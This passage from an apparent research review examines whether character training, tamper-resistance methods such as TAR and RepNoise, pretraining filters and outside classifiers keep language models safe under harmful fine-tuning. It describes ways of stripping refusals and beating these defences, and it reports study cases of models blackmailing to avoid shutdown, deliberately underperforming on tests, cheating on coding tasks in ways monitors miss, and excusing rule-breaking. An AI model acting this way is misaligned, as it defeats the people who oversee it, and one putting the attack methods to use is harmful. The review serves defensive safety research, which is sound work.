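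Emergent misalignment, however, is mixed evidence for trust-based methods. It suggests that a model has broad dispositions, which training might strengthen, but it also shows that fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can damage many of them at once. In the experiments with GPT-4o and incorrect advice described earlier, dangerous answers in the field the model was fine-tuned on appeared at lower doses than misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The model's wider character therefore seems to have held out longer than its narrow behaviour, even without special trait training.

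If refusals depend on character, protecting the character might also protect refusals. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, looked for this link by adding a "compliant persona" pattern to the activations of two chat models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rate on StrongREJECT fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although only 42% of the responses really complied and most of the others were incoherent or leaked only part of an answer. Removing the pattern at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%. This is Zhong and Li's main evidence that the persona controls refusal, but they had added the pattern at the same layer, so removing it there mostly undid their own change. Removing it two layers later is a better test and restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random pattern at that later layer had no effect.

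This suggests that a model's character affects whether it refuses. But the "persona" came from instructions to be compliant, so it may be little more than a tendency not to refuse. Zhong and Li also changed activations temporarily and didn't fine-tune either model.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the theory explains. Nonsense strings that break refusals are an obvious difficulty for it, since reading one wouldn't make a sensible person more willing to help with a crime. The researchers suggest that such strings disrupt the model's portrayal of the Assistant, much as getting an author drunk might change how a character in the story behaves.

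### What OpenAI found

Jagadeesh and colleagues compared two models that started from the same point and had equal amounts of reinforcement learning. The trait model's training data included the 5% of trait conversations, while the baseline's had only OpenAI's standard mix. The trait model did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, which covered subjects from deception to health advice, and the average improvement over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

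The team also ran controls to find the source of the improvement. A model whose trait conversations were all about health improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. This looks like emergent misalignment in reverse, with good behaviour in one field spreading to others. The reward also mattered, not just the choice of conversations. When the team kept the trait conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations.

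To test resistance to hostile prompts, they put a description of a persona in front of each conversation. These are the average scores on five health and mental-health evaluations, where higher is better:

| Persona in the prompt | Baseline | Trait model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Disallowed mental-health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

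The harmful medical persona lowered the baseline's score by 64% and the trait model's by 26%. The careful persona raised both models' scores by about the same amount, so the trait model hadn't simply become less responsive to instructions. The two models had equal training, which makes this a fair comparison of training methods. However, the test was fairly similar to the trait data, which included medical conversations, and the team had requested an adversarial framing for some of the conversations. Running the same test on the model trained without health data would show whether the resistance carries over to unfamiliar subjects.

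The fine-tuning test is more relevant to adversarial fine-tuning but weaker. The team fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, then measured how far their scores fell:

| Evaluation | Fall, model before reinforcement learning | Fall, trait model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
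| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

HealthBench scores medical answers against criteria written by physicians, and the Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The trait model learned to give bad medical advice almost as thoroughly as the comparison model, but the damage spread much less to other subjects.

The main limitation is the comparison model, which had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The trait model had been through a great deal of it, and 95% of that had nothing to do with the trait data. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that heavy reinforcement learning in general might entrench good behaviour. (A later paper on character training cites this as a comparison with a compute-matched baseline, but only the other tests had one.)

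A compute-matched test would run the same attack on the model trained entirely on the standard mix. If that model's misalignment score fell by $s$, the trait model's advantage of 0.28 would split into two parts:

$$0.36-0.08=\underbrace{(0.36-s)}_{\text{reinforcement learning in general}}+\underbrace{(s-0.08)}_{\text{trait training}}.$$

If $s$ were 0.10, nearly all of the advantage would come from reinforcement learning in general, while if it were 0.34, nearly all would come from the traits. OpenAI already had the model needed for this test, since it was the baseline in the other tests. Also attacking the model rewarded for general helpfulness would show whether the trait conversations help without the trait reward.

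The first outcome would matter for RLHF because it would mean reinforcement learning can make behaviour more durable even when it isn't aimed at character. Reinforcement learning might still do little to protect refusals. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models had been trained with it, and further reinforcement learning easily removed their refusals. Jagadeesh and colleagues didn't report a standard refusal test after the medical attack, and they tested only one amount of fine-tuning, which they didn't specify.

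Trait training also made the model refuse more often before any attack. On the alignment evaluations, it refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the compute-matched baseline. In everyday conversations, the refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. The biggest rise was on a test of unhealthy emotional reliance on the model, from 7% to 40%.

To check whether refusals explained the better scores, the team compared only the cases where neither model refused. The trait model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110. But seven of the 20 measured traits it was trained on. On the other 13 the average gain was about 0.06, and on the tests of scheming and of deception in the model's reasoning it was practically zero. Some of the improvement is therefore real and unrelated to refusing, but less than the headline average suggests.

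### Other ways to train character

Researchers have tried several other methods of training character, but have mostly tested them with prompts. The most striking result against jailbreaks comes from Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. They trained models to reply "I do not agree with this statement" to just 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people". None of the statements mentioned the kind of harmful request used in safety tests.

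The training is adversarial, and the attack takes place inside the model. For each statement $x$, an algorithm looks for a small change $\delta$ to the model's activations that makes it agree, and the researchers then train the weights $\theta$ to disagree anyway:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}_\theta(y_{\text{agree}}\mid x,\delta),\qquad \min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}_\theta(y_{\text{disagree}}\mid x,\delta^*).$$

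$\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is the loss on a reply, which is low when the model finds that reply likely, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. The method reduced the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B to nearly zero, both on HarmBench's plain requests and with five kinds of jailbreak. Training took minutes on one graphics processor. The model also refused 66% of a set of harmless requests that sound toxic, up from 53%. When a version of the same technique was used to train the model on thousands of explicitly harmful requests, it refused 99% of the harmless set at a similar level of resistance to attack.

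It is less clear that personality is the reason. Training a model to agree with bad statements and disagree with good ones also eventually lowered the attack success rate, although it badly damaged the model's abilities. A model that learns to say "I do not agree" under pressure may also be learning something close to a refusal. Merzouk and colleagues propose checking this by comparing the model's internal patterns for disagreement and refusal. An earlier version, *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), credited positive traits with the improvement, but the later one got its best results from negative statements alone. Neither result shows how well the method would withstand harmful fine-tuning, because all the attacks were prompts. A method that resists changes to activations might also resist changes to weights, but that would need to be tested separately.

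In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) studied whether a trained character is more than an act. They gave three small open-weight models 11 different characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones. For each character, they wrote roughly ten first-person statements. A larger model wrote the preferred responses for DPO by following these statements, and the small model's ordinary responses were the rejected ones. The small model then wrote reflections on its character and held conversations with itself, and the researchers used 12,000 of these transcripts for SFT.

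The characters were tested only with prompts. In one test, the models were told to drop any role-play and answer as themselves. On average, a classifier recognised the intended character from the response more reliably for the trained models than for models that had only been given a character in the prompt or through changes to their activations. In another test, the trained model had to continue a conversation in which the original model had written the first reply. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's score was 0.95 out of 1 after the full training and 0.79 after DPO alone, so the extra SFT on self-written text seems to have made the character more stable. But the test measured style and personality across all 11 characters, one of them malicious, and did not measure whether any of them would help with a crime. A method that makes good characters stable can presumably make bad ones stable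 too.

Anthropic's work on agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, gives a better reason to think that character generalises. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional test scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training on examples in which the model behaved well in similar scenarios reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well, with a small fraction of the data. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

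*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could end up with different values if the documents they had trained on beforehand described different values.

The improvements that Kutasov and colleagues made lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the improvements would survive an attack. They didn't report a test with hostile fine-tuning, and their test scenarios tempted the model without using jailbreaks. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI another name. This fits the persona theory, since safety training had shaped a character called Claude. It also suggests that an attacker may avoid much of the effect of that training by getting the model to play someone else.

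### Removing refusals while leaving the rest

The clearest evidence that refusals and character can change independently comes from training that deliberately removes refusals. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, used SFT and reinforcement learning to remove refusals from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. This made them "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with every request in order to test for dangerous abilities. Control models trained with SFT on the same amount of harmless data still rarely complied with harmful requests.

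Removing refusals also caused some emergent misalignment, and the models often helped with harmful requests even when a developer instructed them to refuse. Yet they tended to say they regretted a harmful answer when asked about it afterwards. Some of the original character had apparently survived, but it didn't stop them from giving the answer.

The researchers then added character training to the same process. They wrote a constitution for an assistant that complies with every request but otherwise behaves well, and trained the models on questions and, in one version, documents about it. This reduced emergent misalignment and expressions of regret, and made the models better at following instructions to refuse. Compliance with harmful requests stayed high, as intended. The models still often endorsed users' delusions, and those trained on documents deliberately underperformed on some tests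 more often than before.

This study tested fine-tuning, but not whether an existing good character resists it. The character training took place alongside the removal of refusals and supported it. The study does show that a model can lose nearly all its refusals and still behave fairly well otherwise. That is encouraging for someone worried about a rogue assistant, but not for someone worried about a user asking for help with a weapon, because the model would still provide it.

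### Character can be trained away too

Character is vulnerable to fine-tuning because it is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. An attacker who can reward compliance can also reward dishonesty or cruelty. Fine-tuning can also disrupt a model's character even when that isn't the goal. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measured how consistently two Qwen models answered a moral questionnaire while playing assigned characters. Consistency fell by 38% to 47% after fine-tuning on harmful datasets, and by 26% after fine-tuning on good medical advice.

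Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested the objection most directly in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution with rules about avoiding harm, being honest and not cheating on evaluations. The constitution also had rules favouring America and certain cheeses, which made it easy to check whether the training had worked. They used documents, SFT and reinforcement learning, which should have instilled the character thoroughly, and afterwards the model almost always chose the cheeses the constitution favoured.

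They then used reinforcement learning to reward helpful answers to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, while still penalizing the model for complying with harmful requests in plain language. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of the rewritten requests before this training and 82% after 60 steps. The character-trained models started lower and reached 60% by then, but they had caught up by 120 steps. Measured in training steps, the absolute IC50 was below 60 with or without character training. Even when the researchers kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the character-trained models reached 65% by the end.

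A model whose constitution left out the rule on avoiding harm held out about as long, so the delay doesn't seem to come from a disposition against harm. Any good character may help, or extra training of almost any kind may slow later changes. OpenAI's result has the same uncertainty. Khursheed and colleagues didn't give another copy of the model an equal amount of extra refusal training, so their results don't show whether character training or refusal training lasts longer.

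The reasons in the constitution made little difference either. One version gave no reasons for its rules, another said the rules applied because they were in the constitution, and a third derived them from America's interests. Models trained on the three versions gave harmful answers at similar rates after the attack. Kutasov and colleagues found that explaining values improves ordinary behaviour, but this result is some evidence that the benefit doesn't extend to resisting attacks. However, national advantage is a strange reason not to help someone make a weapon, and a better reason might have more effect.

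Some of the character survived. On a test of honesty, the character-trained models lied barely more than before, while the original model's lying increased more. In a second experiment, researchers rewarded models for cheating on coding tasks. The character-trained models learned to cheat on those tasks but still cheated less than the original model on unrelated written ones. In OpenAI's medical experiment, the attack also achieved its immediate aim but did less damage elsewhere.

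Some of the effects of character training that survived were concerning. When the character-trained models gave harmful answers, their written reasoning included an argument that their rules didn't apply 92% of the time, compared with 34% for the original model. One such argument was that a shiv is "just a small weapon". Under the persona theory, the training data fit both a malicious character and one that keeps its principles but finds excuses for breaking them. Character training may have made the second character more likely. The cheating also became harder for monitors to catch.

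Khursheed and colleagues cite two other studies of how long such training lasts, with mixed results. Baines and colleagues found that a small fraction of conflicting data in later fine-tuning erased the effects of training on documents about good behaviour. Schoen and colleagues found that the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly during further reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities. This difference would make sense if character withstands unrelated training much better than training that contradicts it.

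That would make character training useful to a company whose customers fine-tune models in good faith but sometimes include bad data, because bad data in one field would be less likely to worsen the model's behaviour in others. It would protect much less against someone who has the weights and wants one particular kind of forbidden help, since they can train the model directly to give that help and don't need to make it dishonest or cruel as well.

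## Do methods designed to resist fine-tuning do better than RLHF?

Methods designed to resist fine-tuning mostly do no better than RLHF against a determined attacker. Several of them do better than ordinary safety training against small attacks, but later tests with full-strength attacks broke nearly all of them. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data has held up much better. However, filtering can't replace RLHF, because it limits the information a model learns but doesn't train it to refuse harmful requests.

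Some of these methods simulate a fine-tuning attack during safety training. Others disturb the internal representations that harmful fine-tuning would build on, and still others keep harmful material out of the model from the start.

### Simulating the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It starts from a model that already has some ordinary safeguard, such as refusals trained with RLHF or DPO. The developer then fine-tunes a temporary copy on harmful data for 64 steps, measures how unsafe the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the next simulated attack does less damage. This repeats up to 750 times. The objective is

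$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $a(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack $a$, drawn from a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$. The first loss is high when the attacked copy is unsafe, and the second is high when the original loses its general abilities. The two $\lambda$s set the balance between these losses. Working out exactly how each original weight affects the result of 64 training steps would take a lot of computation, so TAR approximates the correction by calculating it at the attacked weights, then applies it to the original ones.

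The choice of the first loss mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to raise the attacker's training loss, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker then recovered. They got better results by rewarding the attacked copy for being as uncertain as possible about the next token.

Their main test used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge without asking for it directly. The team applied TAR to Llama 3 8B Instruct and ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biology version, most 500 steps long. Random guessing would score 25%.

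| | General knowledge (MMLU), before attack | Biology questions, before attack | Biology questions, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU, an earlier unlearning method | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

This was a large improvement on earlier methods, although some attacks were more successful than the average. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by more than 12 points.

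TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals, which are the fairer comparison with RLHF. After five fine-tuning attacks, the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct had an average attack success rate of 72.5% on HarmBench jailbreaks, and the TAR version had 63.9%. TAR also lowered the model's score for conversational quality from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

A later method called SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes SEAM as training the model until harmful and harmless data push its weights in opposing directions. An attacker who trains on harmful data should then also wreck the model's general abilities, which would limit how much harmful training is useful.

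### Safer content or firmer refusals?

Two cheaper methods, Vaccine and Booster, simulate only a small part of an attack. Vaccine works on activations. At each attention layer it finds the direction in which a small change would most increase the loss on refusals, adds a change of size $\rho$ in that direction, and trains the model to refuse anyway. Booster works on weights. It takes one simulated step of harmful training and penalises the model according to how much that step would help the attacker. Its update amounts to minimising

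$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)+\lambda\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}\Big(\theta-\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\Big)\Big],$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, $\epsilon$ is the size of the simulated step and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If one step would cut the harmful loss from 2.0 to 1.5, the bracket is 0.5. If the step would cut it only to 1.9, the bracket is 0.1. The obvious weakness is that Booster looks one step ahead, and a real attacker takes many.

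In September 2026, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, asked whether the two methods protect different things. They aligned Llama-2-7B with SFT on 5,000 refusals, adding Vaccine, Booster or both, and then fine-tuned each version on 500 harmful examples. All three versions refused all ten test prompts before the attack. Afterwards, the team counted refusals and ran the responses through OpenAI's moderation service, where a lower score means safer content:

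| | Refusals after the attack | Moderation score |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 3 of 10 | 0.411 |
| Booster | 5 of 10 | 0.401 |
| Both | 2 of 10 | 0.315 |

The combined version produced the safest content, and Booster alone kept the most refusals. Akram and colleagues suggest that perturbing activations mainly makes the content safer, while perturbing weights mainly preserves refusals. Some evidence supports the claim about activations. In the combined method, raising Vaccine's strength from 0.5 to 4 lowered the moderation score from 0.340 to 0.221, with no clear effect on refusals.

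The second half of the claim has very little support. Varying Booster's strength a thousandfold left refusals at three or four out of ten, and the strongest setting gave the safest content of that series. Vaccine alone had a slightly worse moderation score than Booster alone, which is odd if activations control content. When the team retrained the combined version with identical settings, it refused four prompts instead of two. The two goals might respond to different perturbations, but this experiment can't establish that with ten prompts and one run per setting. It also had no undefended model for comparison, so it doesn't show how much any version gained over plain SFT.

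### Disturbing the representations

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from the idea that safety training hides harmful abilities without removing them. Their method, RepNoise, tries to destroy the information that an attacker would recover. Its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}-\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}.$$

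The first part keeps the model good at harmless text. The middle part pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise at every layer, so that they carry as little information about the text as possible. The last part has a minus sign, so it makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each part.

Rosati and colleagues applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an RLHF model, and attacked it with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers at three learning rates. These are the average harmfulness scores, from 0 to 1, at the middle learning rate:

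| | Before | After 1,000 examples | After 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| With SFT on 10,000 more refusals | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| With Vaccine ($\rho=1$) | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| With RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Same architecture, random weights | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.84 |

More refusal training gave no protection. RepNoise seemed to give almost complete protection, even against fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, when ten had broken Llama 2's alignment in other experiments.

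The last row should have raised doubts, though. A model with random weights has learned nothing, yet training on 10,000 examples was enough to make it imitate harmful text and score 0.84. If RepNoise had only removed information, the RepNoise model should have learned at least as fast when attacked. Its score of 0.13 suggests that something was obstructing the training, which a different training run might avoid.

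### What happened when the attack changed

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the original attack on the published RepNoise model. They used the same code, data and settings, but shuffled the training examples, which the original code had always used in the same order. Results varied widely over five shuffled runs at each learning rate. At the two higher rates, the worst run produced a model almost as harmful as undefended Llama 2 after an attack. The attack succeeded consistently when they replaced the original code with a widely used training library.

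TAR did no better. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of their attacks on the biology version failed completely and that a third recovered only about 45% accuracy. Qi and colleagues repeated each of the three attacks with five random seeds, and the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the original model's accuracy. They traced TAR's apparent strength to the first few steps of fine-tuning, when very large gradients disrupted the model's weights. A gentler learning-rate schedule avoided this. TAR's resistance therefore came partly from obstructing the start of the attack, which its designers had tried to avoid.

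Switching the fine-tuning data to harmless biology text, which TAR is supposed to leave alone, also restored much of the hidden knowledge. An early version of the TAR model rose from about 25% to more than 45% accuracy without any fine-tuning when the researchers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format. The developers corrected a fault in the training data and released a second version without this problem.

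The TAR paper also now claims resistance to fewer fine-tuning steps, down from as many as 5,000 in the version Qi and colleagues examined to hundreds in the revised version. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but independent testers find resistance to several hundred at best.

Qi and colleagues see some value in such defences but want narrower claims about them. They cite the ratings for burglary-resistant safes as an example. One common rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of ordinary tools for 15 minutes, and people don't take this to mean that the safe can't be opened.

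In the broadest test since then, Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three 8-billion-parameter models and again searched for the most damaging attack settings. On Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Booster and three other methods changed the average harmfulness after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

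The TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues published did somewhat better, with a worst-case score of 0.76 against 0.88 for the undefended model. But part of this difference may be due to lost capability, because a less capable model writes vaguer answers, which get lower StrongREJECT scores.

Attackers can also hide harmful material inside otherwise harmless training examples. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* reports that existing defences remain vulnerable to this. One such defence is the constrained loss described earlier, which protects the first few tokens of a response, so its effectiveness depends on where the harmful text appears. The paper instead proposes comparing an aligned reference model with one whose safety has been removed, at every token. If only the unsafe model assigns a token high probability, the method nearly stops the model being fine-tuned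 from learning it. The paper reports that this preserves safety well, but like the constrained loss, the method works only if the provider runs the fine-tuning.

Resistance to fine-tuning isn't enough to protect open-weight models. Kuo and colleagues found that attacks without fine-tuning raised success rates against models protected by TAR or SEAM from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### Keeping the knowledge out

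The methods above try to protect a model that has already learned something dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop it from learning in the first place. Their training objective is ordinary next-token prediction on a smaller dataset:

$$\min_\theta\;-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D\setminus D_{\text{flagged}}}\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $D$ is the pretraining data and $D_{\text{flagged}}$ is the part that a filter removes. A list of keywords flagged documents that might bear on biological weapons. In one version the team discarded everything flagged, about 8% of the documents. In another, a small classifier read the flagged documents from the last stage of pretraining and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

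The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on subjects other than biology. They scored at chance on the biology questions from WMDP when they had to judge each answer separately, and somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because a model can sometimes guess the answer from the wording of the options.

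The researchers then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had left out. The filtered models resisted this better than models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations on harmful text much as RepNoise does. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models, presumably because the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

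This is the strongest result for any method designed to resist fine-tuning. The filtered model holds up better because an attacker has to teach it the subject, whereas an attack on refusals brings back abilities the model already has, which takes very little data.

O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle for an attacker is the data, not the 10,000 fine-tuning steps. Anyone who can run 100 steps can run more, and the whole attack took about 17 hours on two processors. Creating the WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000, and those are fairly harmless stand-ins. Truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need. This is one of the few cases where requiring more fine-tuning might stop some attackers, because the data it needs is scarce.

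However, a filtered model can still use the missing information if it is in the prompt, for example because the model can search the web. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no set of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with information supplied in the prompt. The team also trained models on deliberately false biology, but this didn't help and often raised the filtered models' scores.

The models were small, had no chat training, and were tested only on questions with fixed answers. It isn't known whether filtering would work as well in a much larger model, which might infer some of the missing facts from the rest of its training data.

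### Can pretraining make a model unwilling?

Safety pretraining applies a similar idea to behaviour. Developers filter toxic or otherwise harmful text out of the pretraining data, hoping the model will never learn harmful behaviour. If this worked, it would be a viable alternative to RLHF.

So far, filtering pretraining data for harmful content hasn't protected models in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Maini and colleagues had pretrained on filtered data, and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models pretrained on unfiltered data. Maini and colleagues had also found that filtering sometimes made safety-trained models easier to jailbreak with certain prompts. One possible reason is that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to recognise and refuse it.

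O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensities. A fact about a virus may appear in only a few documents, so removing them from the training data can keep a model from learning it. Complying with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular fact, because any model that can follow instructions can follow harmful ones, and a few examples are enough to train it to do so. This hypothesis fits the results, but no experiment has yet tested it directly by filtering the same models' training data for both.

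Safety-pretrained models also need to be tested against attacks other than fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tests three models, one of them safety-pretrained, argues that people running their own copy of a model can often manipulate its prompts or internal representations for much less than it would cost to retrain it.

### What these methods cost

TAR's losses were larger than its original tests suggested. Qi and colleagues compared the second TAR model with the Llama 3 8B Instruct it came from:

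| | Before TAR | After TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful responses on HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The model often wrote nonsense, including in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". It also complied with harmful requests outside biology more often, so training it to hide one kind of knowledge had weakened its existing refusals.

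Other defences can reduce a model's abilities just as much. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, two of them cut the Llama models' scores on the MMLU-Pro ability test from 38–46% to 7–9%, and average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. Booster did less damage, lowering Llama 3 8B Instruct's score by 14 points with its standard settings and by 8 after Hossain and colleagues had tuned it.

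Resisting harmful training also conflicts with allowing useful training. Rosati and colleagues made trainability on harmless tasks one of their four conditions for a good defence, and report that RepNoise meets it. The condition is difficult to meet, as the TAR results show. A biologist might reasonably want to fine-tune a model on harmless biology, but such training was one of the things that brought the hidden knowledge back. A developer could block it too, but the model would be less useful.

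### Added to RLHF

None of these methods replaces RLHF. TAR starts from a model with existing safeguards, and for refusals it uses the DPO loss to score the attacked copy. Rosati and colleagues built RepNoise on an RLHF model. Vaccine and Booster change how a developer trains refusals but don't remove the need for that training. A model pretrained on filtered data would still need post-training to hold a conversation and to refuse harmful requests on subjects the filter didn't cover.

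Hossain and colleagues ran the most useful comparison of attack strengths. Along with their full-strength attack, they tried a weak one, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, and tuned two of the defences specifically against it. Booster cut harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the pretrained Llama 3 8B. A version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Under the full-strength attack, all of these models had harmfulness scores of at least 0.82.

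The defences can increase the amount of fine-tuning an attack needs, in some cases enough to raise the IC50, but they don't remove the vulnerability. They are mainly useful to a company that sells fine-tuning, because its limits on steps and data restrict an attacker to something like the weak attack. Someone who has downloaded the weights doesn't face those limits and can keep training.

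## Do filters and monitors outlast what is trained into the model?

A filter outside the model outlasts trained behaviour as long as the developer controls the computer that runs both, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights but not the filter. When people can download the weights, the filter is the weaker protection, because they can run the model without it. Probes, which read a model's internal activations, fall in between. One probe still stopped most harmful responses after fine-tuning had removed the model's refusals, so some of what the model had learned about harm seems to have survived.

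### Two meanings of control

Control-based methods include trained refusal rules and outside checks, and fine-tuning affects the two very differently. A trained rule, such as declining any request for malware, is stored in the same weights as honesty or concern for others, so an attacker who can change one can change the other. An outside check, such as a classifier that blocks harmful responses, is separate from those weights, so fine-tuning the model does not change it. For adversarial fine-tuning, whether a safeguard is in the weights therefore matters more than whether it relies on trust or control.

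RLHF can train either a rule or something closer to a disposition, because it makes a model more likely to do whatever the reward model scores highly. For example, a user might ask how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. If refusing questions about overdoses scores highly, the model learns a rule. It learns something closer to a disposition if high scores go to honesty and care, in which case the best response might give the safe daily limit and ask whether the user is all right.

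Reinforcement learning can also reward harm, as Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, showed with two open-weight models. In their method, the model writes a group of responses to one prompt and a judge scores each of them. Training then depends on how each response compares with the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average score, and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the scores. Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If every score changes sign, so does every $A_i$, and the procedure that trained a model to refuse will train it to comply. Rewarding compliance raised the harmfulness of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to AdvBench from 1.04 to nearly 5, on a scale from 1 to 5.

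### What fine-tuning can reach

A model with an outside filter has two sets of weights. The model, with weights $\theta$, writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The filter $F$, with its own weights $\phi$, then decides what the user sees:

$$\text{output}=\begin{cases}y & \text{if } F_\phi(x,y)=0,\\ \text{a refusal} & \text{if } F_\phi(x,y)=1.\end{cases}$$

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights but not the filter's, because the filter's weights don't appear in the training loss. A customer of a fine-tuning service can train the model to write harmful text, but the same filter still checks its output.

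Someone who has downloaded the model has $\theta$ and can ignore $F$. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe outside filters as trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. They also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

Developers can also switch a filter off. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, OpenAI had disabled the deployment safeguards on one of its models at the time of an incident in 2026. Developers may have good reasons to do this, such as testing how the model behaves without safeguards, but the trained behaviour is then the only protection left.

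### How good can an outside check be?

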